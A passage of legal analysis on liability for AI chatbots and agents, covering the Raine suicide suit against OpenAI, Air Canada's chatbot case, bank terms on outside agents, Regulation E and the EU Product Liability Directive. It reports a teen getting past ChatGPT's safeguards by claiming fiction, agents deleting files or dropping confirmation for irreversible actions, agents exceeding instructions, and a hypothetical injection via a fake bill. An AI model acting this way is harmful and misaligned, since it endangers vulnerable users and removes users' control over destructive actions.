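The number of warnings means little without the number of messages that called for one. The family's lawyers, in their *News Alert* (2025), say that Adam's chats rose to about 300 a day in April, of which 17% contained self-harm language. That is about 51 a day. OpenAI counted 100 referrals over roughly nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, but at April's rate they would cover only about two days. The lawyers chose how to count self-harm language, and not every such message needs a referral. Still, the comparison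 suggests that repeating the hotline number was not working, and that OpenAI could have seen this. Tesla had the same problem with George McGee's 23 strikeouts.

Most warnings also depend on the reader wanting to avoid the harm. A person warned that a ladder may slip will usually hold on tighter, but a suicidal person may not respond to a warning by taking more care. So it seems wrong to treat Adam's "failure to heed warnings" as ordinary carelessness. Device regulators prefer a safer design to a warning even when the users are trained nurses, and the reasons for that preference are much stronger in Adam's case.

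The Raines say a safer design was available. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). After the suit, the company introduced controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the teenager may be in distress. In California, a jury can't treat later improvements like these as proof of negligence, but it can consider them in a strict liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

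The argument about circumvention depends on how OpenAI had told ChatGPT to treat a user's harmless explanation for a request. The original complaint says that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. If so, when Adam said he was inventing a character, ChatGPT accepted the explanation partly because OpenAI had told it to.

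ChatGPT had months of Adam's earlier messages, and a person who had read them would have had good reason to doubt his latest explanation. Asking him what he meant might have achieved little, since he could have repeated the same story.

In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules twice. According to the lawyers' summary, ChatGPT was originally supposed to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to continue them without encouraging or enabling self-harm, and in February 2025 to "take care in risky situations". The lawyers say this changes the theory of the case from recklessness to intentional misconduct. Ostrovsky (2025) notes that the change could increase the damages.

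OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the first change, because refusing to talk to a suicidal person may leave them more isolated. The family's two complaints seem to conflict over whether ChatGPT was still instructed to refuse, but they may be describing different things, since a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request without ending the conversation. The second change looks harder to defend if the lawyers have described it fairly, but they wrote their summary to attract attention to the case.

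Even if the misuse defence fails, OpenAI may gain from blaming Adam or other people. A Californian defendant generally pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for the loss of a child's companionship. Any fault a jury assigns to Adam, or to people who failed to notice his distress, would therefore reduce what the company owes. His earlier suicidal thoughts raise the separate question of whether he would have died without ChatGPT, but they do not excuse a maker whose product made a vulnerable person's situation worse.

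### Is a chatbot a product?

The rules on defective products help the Raines only if ChatGPT is a product. The leading ruling on that question comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to continue. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested Conway's reasoning. Courts in California do not have to follow it.

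Her distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot, because the design determines the words. For example, a rule that a model should assume good intentions is a design choice, but it does harm only through what the model writes. OpenAI wants the dispute treated as one about content, and argues that the Raines' claims are barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which has largely shielded websites from liability for what other people post. It is uncertain whether the law covers chatbots, and the argument looks weak because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies.

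AI agents that delete files should be easier to classify. The script that deleted Craig's 48,218 files expressed no opinion, so neither side would need to argue about free speech. A maker could still argue that it supplied a service, and claims for lost data would be difficult because courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss.

### The airline that told a customer to check

Companies also argue that users should have verified what an AI system told them. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

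Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

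Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also rejected what it understood as Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

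The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning is strongest when a company's chatbot describes the company's own policies, because the company, unlike the customer, knows the answer. A user who asks ChatGPT about medicine or tax is relying on a general tool, often with a nearby notice that it can make mistakes. Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers without giving the tribunal the relevant part. A company with a clear, visible warning would have had a better case.

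Still, the decision shows a weakness in any argument that the user should have checked the answer. The airline had offered the chatbot as a source of information, and a customer who had to read the policy page anyway would have gained nothing by asking it.

### What the companies promise, and what their terms take back

AI companies describe their models as good at working out what people want. In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to follow the "letter and spirit" of instructions, considering intent and context as well as wording. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, which includes attending to "underlying goals and unstated standards" and interpreting requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

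The same companies' terms of use put most of the risk of a bad interpretation on the user. The table compares these documents with the two companies' 2025 consumer terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should infer | The intent behind an instruction | Underlying goals and unstated standards |
| Who checks the result | The user, before using or sharing the output | The user, before relying on outputs or actions |
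| Who is responsible | The user, for both input and output | The user, for inputs and for Claude's actions |
| Most the company will pay | What the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more | What the user paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more |

Someone with a $20-a-month subscription could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. If an agent deleted snapshots worth $50,000, those sums would cover about 0.5% and 0.2% of the loss. A user of a free version could recover $100.

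The liability caps apply only as far as the law allows. They are unlikely to stop a claim like the Raines', but they are a serious obstacle for someone who has lost files, because courts are more willing to enforce them against financial losses. Business customers sign separate contracts and may negotiate better terms. EU law bars some exclusions of liability outright. If an agent makes a payment by mistake, the bank's terms also apply.

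The two sets of documents don't strictly contradict each other. A company can sincerely train a model to understand people and also warn that it will sometimes fail. The advice to check is reasonable for text, since a user can read a draft contract before signing it. It makes much less sense for actions, which may be finished before the user can check them, as happened while William Baude was at lunch.

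A company can make the advice possible to follow by having its agent show the user a plan and wait for approval. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, because stopping for confirmation is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

### Should a promise to infer intent raise the maker's duty?

One argument for a higher duty is that the maker has taken over a job users once did themselves. If a company invites people to say what they want in ordinary words and lets its software decide which folder to delete, it should expect them to stop specifying folders. American law often requires someone who takes on a task for another person to do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to take it on.

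The documents could also serve as evidence. If an agent permanently deleted a user's files without asking, the user could cite the passage about destructive actions in Anthropic's constitution to show that the company knew about pausing to ask and thought it usually worth doing. That would make it hard for the company to argue that a pause was impractical.

The companies' best reply is that these documents describe what they are trying to achieve. Training is unreliable, and both firms admit their models do not always behave as intended. If courts treated every published aim as a guarantee, companies would publish less or aim lower, and a firm that disclosed nothing would be safer from lawsuits than one that explained itself. Users and researchers would know less about how the models are supposed to work. The companies can also argue that they don't know what a customer's files are worth,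 and that a $20 subscription cannot include insurance against every loss.

This is a good reason not to treat the documents as guarantees, but a weaker reason to ignore them. American courts commonly let juries consider a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, without automatically treating a breach of those rules as negligence. The duty would depend mainly on what the software could do and what the company let it do without asking, so a company that published nothing would owe the same care. The argument about price supports a limit on damages, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be the same for an agent that showed its plan and one that deleted the files without warning.

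A higher duty to look for hidden intentions in cases like Adam Raine's could also lead chatbots to treat innocent people with suspicion. Novelists write about suicide, and most people who say they are building a character are telling the truth. A reasonable duty would allow ChatGPT to accept that explanation from a stranger in a first message, but would be much stricter if the user had been describing his own suicidal thoughts for months.

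## Banks and AI agents: when a mistaken payment counts as authorised

AI companies' terms leave users to bear most of the cost of an agent's mistakes. In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks adopted a similar position, so a customer whose agent sends too much money may get no compensation from either the bank or the AI company. Whether the customer can recover the money then depends largely on a consumer protection law from 1978, when the usual concern was a stolen cash card.

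### What the banks announced

On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because the risk was too great for clients and for JPMorgan (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). He also warned that customers who give an outside AI agent access to their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Nine days later Axios reported that major banks were finding such agents inside customer accounts and rapidly rewriting their terms (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

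Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The new section itself is firmer, stating that an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, adds that the customer is liable even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless consumer law provides otherwise. The bank also accepts no duty to check whether the customer had allowed a request.

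Citi's terms are harsher in one respect. They make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Citi's statement on access and describes Bank of America's plans.

| Bank | Access for outside agents | Position on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
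| Wells Fargo | The bank may restrict or block them | An agent's request counts as the customer's own |
| Citi | No logging in or transacting; approved providers can view data | The customer is responsible, even after a hack |
| JPMorgan Chase | No use of customers' passwords; data sharing through approved channels | The customer is responsible for granting access |
| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposit accounts | The bank is working out who is liable |
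| PNC | Limits on transfers and payments | Its chief executive wants AI developers to bear responsibility |

Wells Fargo already treated human helpers in much the same way. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) counts transactions by a customer's delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". But the bank requires each delegate to have a separate username and offers tools to restrict a delegate to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password can do whatever the customer can. Similar limits on agents would prevent many of the losses that the new terms assign to customers.

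### The banks' reasons

Banks mainly cite security. An agent using a customer's password looks much like the customer, and Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether the customer directed what it does. Her sources also said that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but a bank that doesn't know what the customer asked for can't be sure the agent departed from it. The sources were anonymous. They said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, but the bank denied having observed any rogue agents on its platforms. Banks still have good reason to be cautious about logins they can't identify.

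Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, made this argument more precisely, saying that the problem was outside agents borrowing customers' credentials and operating beyond Schwab's control, not AI itself. 凤凰网 reports that Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances and investment research but not transfer money.

Banks may also want to keep cheap deposits. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could keep comparing interest rates and move customers' idle cash to whoever paid most. American current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, or $10 a year on $10,000, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, or $330 to $500. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, dismissed the worry as greatly exaggerated because customers can already move their money online in minutes.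 But most customers don't bother to, and an agent would do it for them.

Either motive could explain why a bank blocks outside agents, but neither explains why the customer should pay when one gets through and makes a mistake. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks are also building their own AI assistants, so they gain something if outside agents look risky. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, thinks AI developers should bear responsibility for transactions that go wrong, and compared technology companies to children with a new toy.

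### How Regulation E decides

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the Regulation E that puts it into practice, cover most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. They don't protect businesses, although Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's terms on agents apply to business banking too. For a consumer who disputes a transfer, the law works roughly as follows:

1. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.
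2. There is an important exception. If the consumer gave that person the card, password or other means of access, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised. The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.
3. If the transfer was unauthorised, the law limits the consumer's loss. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. After that the limit is generally $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement may also have to bear later losses that a report would have prevented.
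4. In a lawsuit over the consumer's liability, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

The official commentary on the exception gives the example of a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access. If that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers. Under agency law, liability would usually depend on what the human agent had authority to do, and perhaps on what the bank could reasonably have believed. Under Regulation E, the bank doesn't have to investigate this, which makes sense when it has no way of knowing what a mother told her son he could withdraw.

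Carelessness has surprisingly little effect on a consumer's liability. A consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card and loses it keeps the $50 limit on liability if they report the loss in time, because the commentary bars banks from using negligence to raise it. Yet someone who chooses a reputable agent, gives it precise instructions and checks its work may have no limit. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) aptly describes Regulation E as turning a shared password into "a liability transfer".

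### Is an AI agent "a person"?

The exception applies to a person who received access from the consumer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. This seems to help the consumer, since a bank can't rely on the exception if the consumer gave the password only to software.

A bank has two good answers. One is that the agent is a tool, like a scheduled payment, so the consumer initiated the transfer. The transfer then fails the first step and was never unauthorised. The other is that the person who initiated the transfer is the company that runs the agent. Because the consumer gave that company the password, the exception applies as it would to a co-worker. A court could accept either answer, and both leave the loss with the consumer.

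The consumer's best argument depends on how the agent gained access to the account. Many financial apps connect through a token, a digital key that the bank issues after the customer approves the connection. Regulation E defines an access device as something the consumer can use to initiate transfers. If only the agent's company can use the token, the consumer arguably never gave that company an access device. The exception would not apply, and a transfer well beyond the company's authority could be unauthorised. This reading is respectable but technical, and a judge might think that approving a connection is close enough to handing over a password. It also doesn't help customers whose bank lets outside tools view accounts but not make transfers.

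Regulators wrote these rules for people and have done little to adapt them to AI agents. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, issued a rule on sharing bank data in 2024, banks asked for protection against losses caused by outside apps, but the bureau left the existing liability rules in place. 凤凰网 notes that no federal law comprehensively divides responsibility between an AI agent's developer, the business that deploys it and the user. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee in September 2026 that AI labs should not have immunity and that developers should be responsible for their products. His position would help a customer who sued the agent's developer, but it would not require the bank to refund a payment.

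### A $200 bill and a $2,000 payment

Suppose a customer owes her electricity company $200. She has given an AI agent her bank password, and it sends $2,000 from her current account by ordinary electronic transfer.

If she typed "pay the electricity company $2,000", she made a slip and the agent did what she asked. The transfer was authorised, so Regulation E doesn't limit her loss. She has some complaint against the agent's maker, because the agent could easily have compared her figure with the bill and asked about it. But her best remedy is against the electricity company, which is holding $1,800 that she never owed. American courts generally let people recover money they paid by mistake, even carelessly, unless the recipient has relied on the payment in a way that would make returning it unfair. The company would probably refund the money or credit her account. She would have more trouble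 recovering an overdraft fee or any costs from a rent payment that failed in the meantime.

Now suppose she wrote only "pay the electricity bill". The bill gave $200 as the amount due and $2,000 as the estimated cost for the year, and the agent paid $2,000. She did nothing wrong, but her position against the bank is hardly better. Wells Fargo's terms treat the request as hers, and Regulation E probably does too, for the reasons above. She can still ask the electricity company to refund the extra $1,800. Her claim against the agent's maker is stronger, but a typical liability cap on a $20-a-month subscription would limit it to $240, about 13% of the overpayment.

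A hijacking is more serious because the money goes to a stranger who won't give it back. If the stranger steals the password from the agent's records and logs in, the transfer is fairly clearly unauthorised, because the customer never gave the stranger access. If she reports the theft in time, she loses at most $50 and the bank bears at least $1,950. Citi's term about hacked agents should not change this, because a contract can't raise a consumer's liability above the limits in Regulation E. But a customer who believes the term might not make a claim.

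Suppose instead that the stranger, without obtaining the password, sends a fake bill containing hidden instructions for the agent to pay $2,000 into his account, and the agent obeys. The customer can argue that the stranger initiated the transfer by fraud, using the agent as his instrument. She can point to the commentary, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. The bank can reply that the stranger never obtained any means of access, and that the agent made the transfer with access she had given it. On that view the agent resembles a co-worker whom a fraudster has tricked. She could lose $50 or less if her reading is right, and the full $2,000 if the bank's is.

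It would be odd for the result to depend on whether the stranger copied the password or manipulated the software that held it, since the customer could do equally little about either.

The customer's protection also depends on the method of payment. Wire transfers generally fall outside Regulation E, and under the May version of its agreement Wells Fargo holds a customer to any wire order that passes its security checks, even one the customer did not authorise. An agent that chooses a wire for speed therefore leaves the customer with weaker protection, and few customers would think to forbid wires.

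The outcome could be quite different if the assistant belonged to the bank. Under the same agreement, Wells Fargo must return the money if it causes an incorrect amount to leave an account, and federal law makes a bank liable for failing to carry out a customer's instructions in the correct amount. A bank whose own assistant read $2,000 from a $200 bill would therefore be in a weak position. It might cite another clause, which makes customers responsible for "ambiguities" in the information they provide. "Pay the electricity bill" is not very ambiguous when the bill states the amount due, but "pay what I owe them" might be if the customer also had an old debt. Under the November terms, customers are also responsible for what people with access to their accounts do through Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

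### Undoing an error made with someone else's system

Another American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, does let people undo some of their own mistakes. It is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Section 10 covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. The individual can undo the effect of the error if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it.

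To use this right, the individual must tell the other party about the error promptly after learning of it and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and they must not have used it or benefited from it. The other party can't remove the right by contract.

Suppose the customer pays on the electricity company's website without an AI agent. She types 2000 instead of 200, and the site takes the money as soon as she presses enter. Section 10 is designed for mistakes like this, at least between her and the company. (The Act excludes some payment transactions, such as wires, which have their own rules.) If the site had first displayed "You are about to pay $2,000" with a button to go back, section 10 would not help her, whether or not she read the message, because she would have had a chance to correct the error.

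The rule gives companies a good reason to add a confirmation page. It also treats slips as something designers should expect, much as medical device regulators do.

Section 10 fits badly when the customer's own agent fills in the page, because it requires an error "made by the individual". Here the customer asked for the right thing and her software entered the wrong figure. The Act defines electronic agents separately from individuals, so a court reading the words closely would probably conclude that the section does not apply.

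One could fairly argue the opposite, because the Act generally treats what a person's electronic agent does as that person's act. Two programs can therefore form a binding contract without their owners' knowledge. If the agent's entry of $2,000 binds the customer as her own act, the error in that entry could be hers too, and she should be able to undo it on the same terms. But the same reasoning works against her if the site displayed a confirmation page and the agent clicked through it. She would then have had her opportunity to correct the mistake, although she never saw the page.

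She might argue that the agent belongs to its maker, so she was dealing with another party's system when she gave it her request. This may be right for some purposes. If she accidentally bought a more expensive subscription from the maker by talking to its agent, section 10 might let her cancel it. But it would not let her undo the payment to the electricity company, because that company did not operate the agent that gave her no chance to correct the mistake.

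Where section 10 does not apply, the Act leaves the matter to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. That may be enough to recover an overpayment on a bill. If the agent ordered the wrong quantity of goods, the customer would typically need to show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the sale would be grossly unfair. A shop might have reason to suspect a mistake in an order for ten printers from a home address, but an order for two would look normal.

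### Signed records of what the user approved

Many of these disputes depend on what the user approved, which the bank and the shop usually can't see. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, is meant to record this in a form that the user, the bank and the shop can all check. The user signs the record, called a "mandate", with a secret digital key, normally stored on their phone. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. If someone later changes an amount in the mandate from $200 to $2,000, the signature no longer matches.

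In the version Google announced, the protocol works differently depending on whether the user is there when the purchase happens:

- If the user is present, the agent assembles a purchase and the shop signs an offer stating the items and price. The user sees the final offer and signs a "cart mandate" for exactly that purchase.
- If the user will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance. It sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. It can also include the agent's own description of what it understood the user to want. The agent can then buy when an offer meets the conditions.

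A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present. This would help banks tell agents from people. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing another standard, Poppy, which according to Hong covers how an agent identifies itself and gets a customer's permission.

Signed mandates would settle some versions of the electricity dispute. If the customer signed for $200 and the agent submitted $2,000, the record would prove that she did not approve the larger amount, and a system that checked it should reject the payment. If she signed for $2,000, the record would prove that her key approved that sum, but not that she read the number or that the agent described the bill correctly before asking her to sign. Users who approve almost every permission prompt will presumably sign many mandates with as little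 attention.

A good record may also be less useful against a bank than it seems. Under the exception in Regulation E, a customer who gave the agent access can be liable even if she proves that it exceeded its authority. Her signed mandate would be better evidence against the agent's maker. The mandate could help against the bank if the bank received it, saw a limit of $200 and paid $2,000 anyway. But Wells Fargo's terms disclaim any duty to check what the customer allowed, and a bank has little incentive to start checking if that makes the bank easier to sue.

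Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, which would give every payment an exact approval. Hong describes a similar arrangement at the German bank Scalable Capital, where customers can place trades through AI assistants but must approve each one, and the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals. This arrangement suits trades better than household bills, because a customer who has to approve every bill saves little effort by using an assistant.

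The alternative is an intent mandate, and how well it protects the customer depends on how narrow it is. Suppose her electricity bills usually run from $150 to $300, and she lets the agent pay the electricity company up to $300 a month. The mandate would block the $2,000 payment and any payment to a stranger's account, and the agent could overpay a $200 bill by at most $100. The drawback is that a $340 bill in January would cause an interruption.

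She might instead sign a mandate to "pay my household bills" up to $2,500 a month, because she doesn't want to list every company or be interrupted. The mistaken $2,000 payment would then be within the limit, and a stranger's fake invoice for roof repairs might be too. Her signature would leave little doubt that she had authorised the agent to pay household bills, but the parties would still have to argue about whether she meant that invoice, just as they would about whether a snapshot counts as an old backup.

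## The EU Product Liability Directive: which losses move to the maker

If an AI agent deletes a European user's family photographs, its maker may have to pay compensation under the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024, Directive 2024/2853), even if the maker was not careless. The maker cannot use its terms of use to avoid this liability. The directive will give little help to a European whose agent overpays a bill. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

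### Where and when it applies

By late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had transposed the directive into national law, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its version on 8 October, but five days before the deadline Austria still had no government bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

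If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, its users generally can't enforce it directly against a company, because a directive binds governments. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive where they can, but they may not be able to read a 1980s statute as covering deleted files.

The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An agent launched in 2025 stays under the old law, which did not mention software or lost data and excluded the first €500 of property damage. It comes under the new law if the maker substantially modifies it, including through an update. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4(18) if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, alters or increases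 a hazard. AI companies often replace their models, so some early disputes may well be about whether a new model was a substantial modification.

### What the user has to prove

Article 4(1) makes software a product, and the preamble extends this to software that runs in the cloud. This settles in the EU much of what American courts are still arguing about in the chatbot cases. Information is not a product, so a maker might escape a claim over bad advice, but that exclusion would not cover a deletion, because the software carries it out.

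Under Article 10(1), the user must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. If a defective model made the whole agent defective, Articles 8 and 12 generally let the user claim the full loss from either the model's supplier or the company that sold the agent, so the user doesn't have to wait while they dispute who is responsible.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the general public may expect, considering reasonably foreseeable use and any ability the product has to learn after sale. The preamble adds that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the preamble, a maker that designs a product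 to be able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. The agent that saved a note to stop asking for confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", would be a good test of that rule.

The test for a defect concerns safety, not fitness for use, so an agent that misreads a request and opens the wrong report is annoying but not defective. An agent that permanently deletes files on an ambiguous request can be defective, at least when it could have moved them to a bin. But under Article 7(3), a user cannot prove a defect just by pointing to a better product, so a maker that adds a bin next year does not admit that this year's version was defective.

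The user may not know why the agent chose those files. Article 9 lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the user has presented a plausible claim, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the user shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because it would mean explaining how an AI system works internally, Article 10(4) requires the user to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. If the Directive covered the loss, a user in a dispute like the one over Kiro could ask for the logs and the internal postmortem instead of relying on the company's account.

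Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse a user's award if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. Under Article 13(1), a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes. In the Key Largo case, the driver George McGee's share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed the victims. Under the directive, a liable maker would owe the victims the whole sum and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law.

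Article 15 stops makers from limiting or excluding this liability by contract. A clause that caps damages at a year's subscription fees has no effect on a claim under the Directive, though it may still apply to losses the Directive does not cover.

### Photographs, work files and a payment

Suppose a user in Germany asks an agent to "delete the old backups". The agent mistakes a folder called "old phone" for a backup and permanently deletes the only copies of ten years of family photographs. The same request could have destroyed a translator's client files. In a third case, the agent is told to "pay the electricity bill" and sends €2,000 instead of €200.

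| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | What the user could recover under it | Effect of the user's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective | The cost of recovering them; sentimental value only if national law allows | May reduce the award or remove it |
| Professional files | No | Nothing | No award to reduce |
| €1,800 overpayment | No | Nothing | No award to reduce |

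The photographs fall under Article 6(1)(c), which covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If a recovery firm charges €800 to restore them, the maker owes €800. If nobody can restore them, the award may be smaller, because family photographs have almost no market value and the Directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Germany's draft followed its general civil law on non-material loss. German law mostly reserves such awards for harms like bodily injury, so the user might have a valid claim but recover very little.

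The user's fault could reduce even that. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have avoided or lessened the damage. Not keeping a second copy also affects the size of the loss, and a court that took off 25% for it would leave the user with €600. But many people keep only one copy of their photographs, and a court might not call that negligent. If the agent had asked "Permanently delete 9,000 photographs in 'old phone'?" and the user had clicked yes, the maker would have a much better argument, and the agent might not be defective at all. The case is less clear if the user approved the deletion on the fiftieth routine prompt. The maker should have foreseen such an approval, which helps to prove a defect, but the court could still treat it as fault when setting the award.

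The translator did the same thing as the owner of the photographs, but she recovers nothing. For physical property, the Directive excludes only things that a person uses exclusively for work, so she could claim for a laptop that she also uses at home. For data, the preamble excludes any professional use, which would also have ruled out a claim for William Baude's lecture notes. The European Parliament and the Council justified the exclusion for data by the risk of too many lawsuits. That is a reason to limit the cost of claims, but it is unrelated to who was at fault, and the exclusion leaves out freelancers who have no more bargaining power than other consumers. Companies cannot claim at all, because Article 5 protects only natural persons.

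The translator can still sue under national contract or negligence law, which the Directive leaves intact. Under those laws, she may have to prove carelessness, and the maker can try to rely on its liability cap.

The overpayment is a purely financial loss, which is not enough on its own to create liability under the directive's preamble. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this exclusion alongside JPMorgan's warning that customers will bear such losses themselves. The European customer can therefore rely only on payment law and whatever the electricity company will refund, much like an American customer under Regulation E.

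The Directive treats lost data and lost money differently, which can produce odd results. Suppose an agent deletes a private file that holds the only key to €5,000 of cryptocurrency. Article 6(2) covers all material losses that result from destroying the data, so the user could argue that the maker owes the full €5,000. If the agent had instead sent the €5,000 to the wrong address, the user would have no claim under the Directive.

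### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market, has its own definition of foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) covers use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess and address the risks of such misuse.

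On this definition, a vague request such as "delete the old backups" is intended use, not misuse, because makers sell agents to people who want to give short instructions in ordinary words. Approving prompts without reading them might be misuse if the instructions tell users to review each one, but it is so predictable that a provider would have to plan for it.

The definition will rarely determine the outcome of a case about deleted files, because an agent that tidies a home computer would not normally be high-risk and the AI Act gives an injured user no right to compensation. But if a high-risk system broke one of the Act's safety requirements, and that requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage the user suffered, the user could rely on the Directive's presumption that the product was defective.

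### The law that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, could have helped people like the translator. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could in some cases have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Because the proposal built on national fault law, it was not limited to private data. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). It withdrew the proposal because it wanted simpler rules and a more competitive economy.

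Members of the European Parliament argued about AI liability again on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in a house, nobody calls it innovative, and people hold its manufacturer liable. She wanted a law that also covered AI development and testing. Agents had already caused trouble at that stage, and the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents had hacked other organisations.

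Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that Europe needed less regulation and already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The split does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

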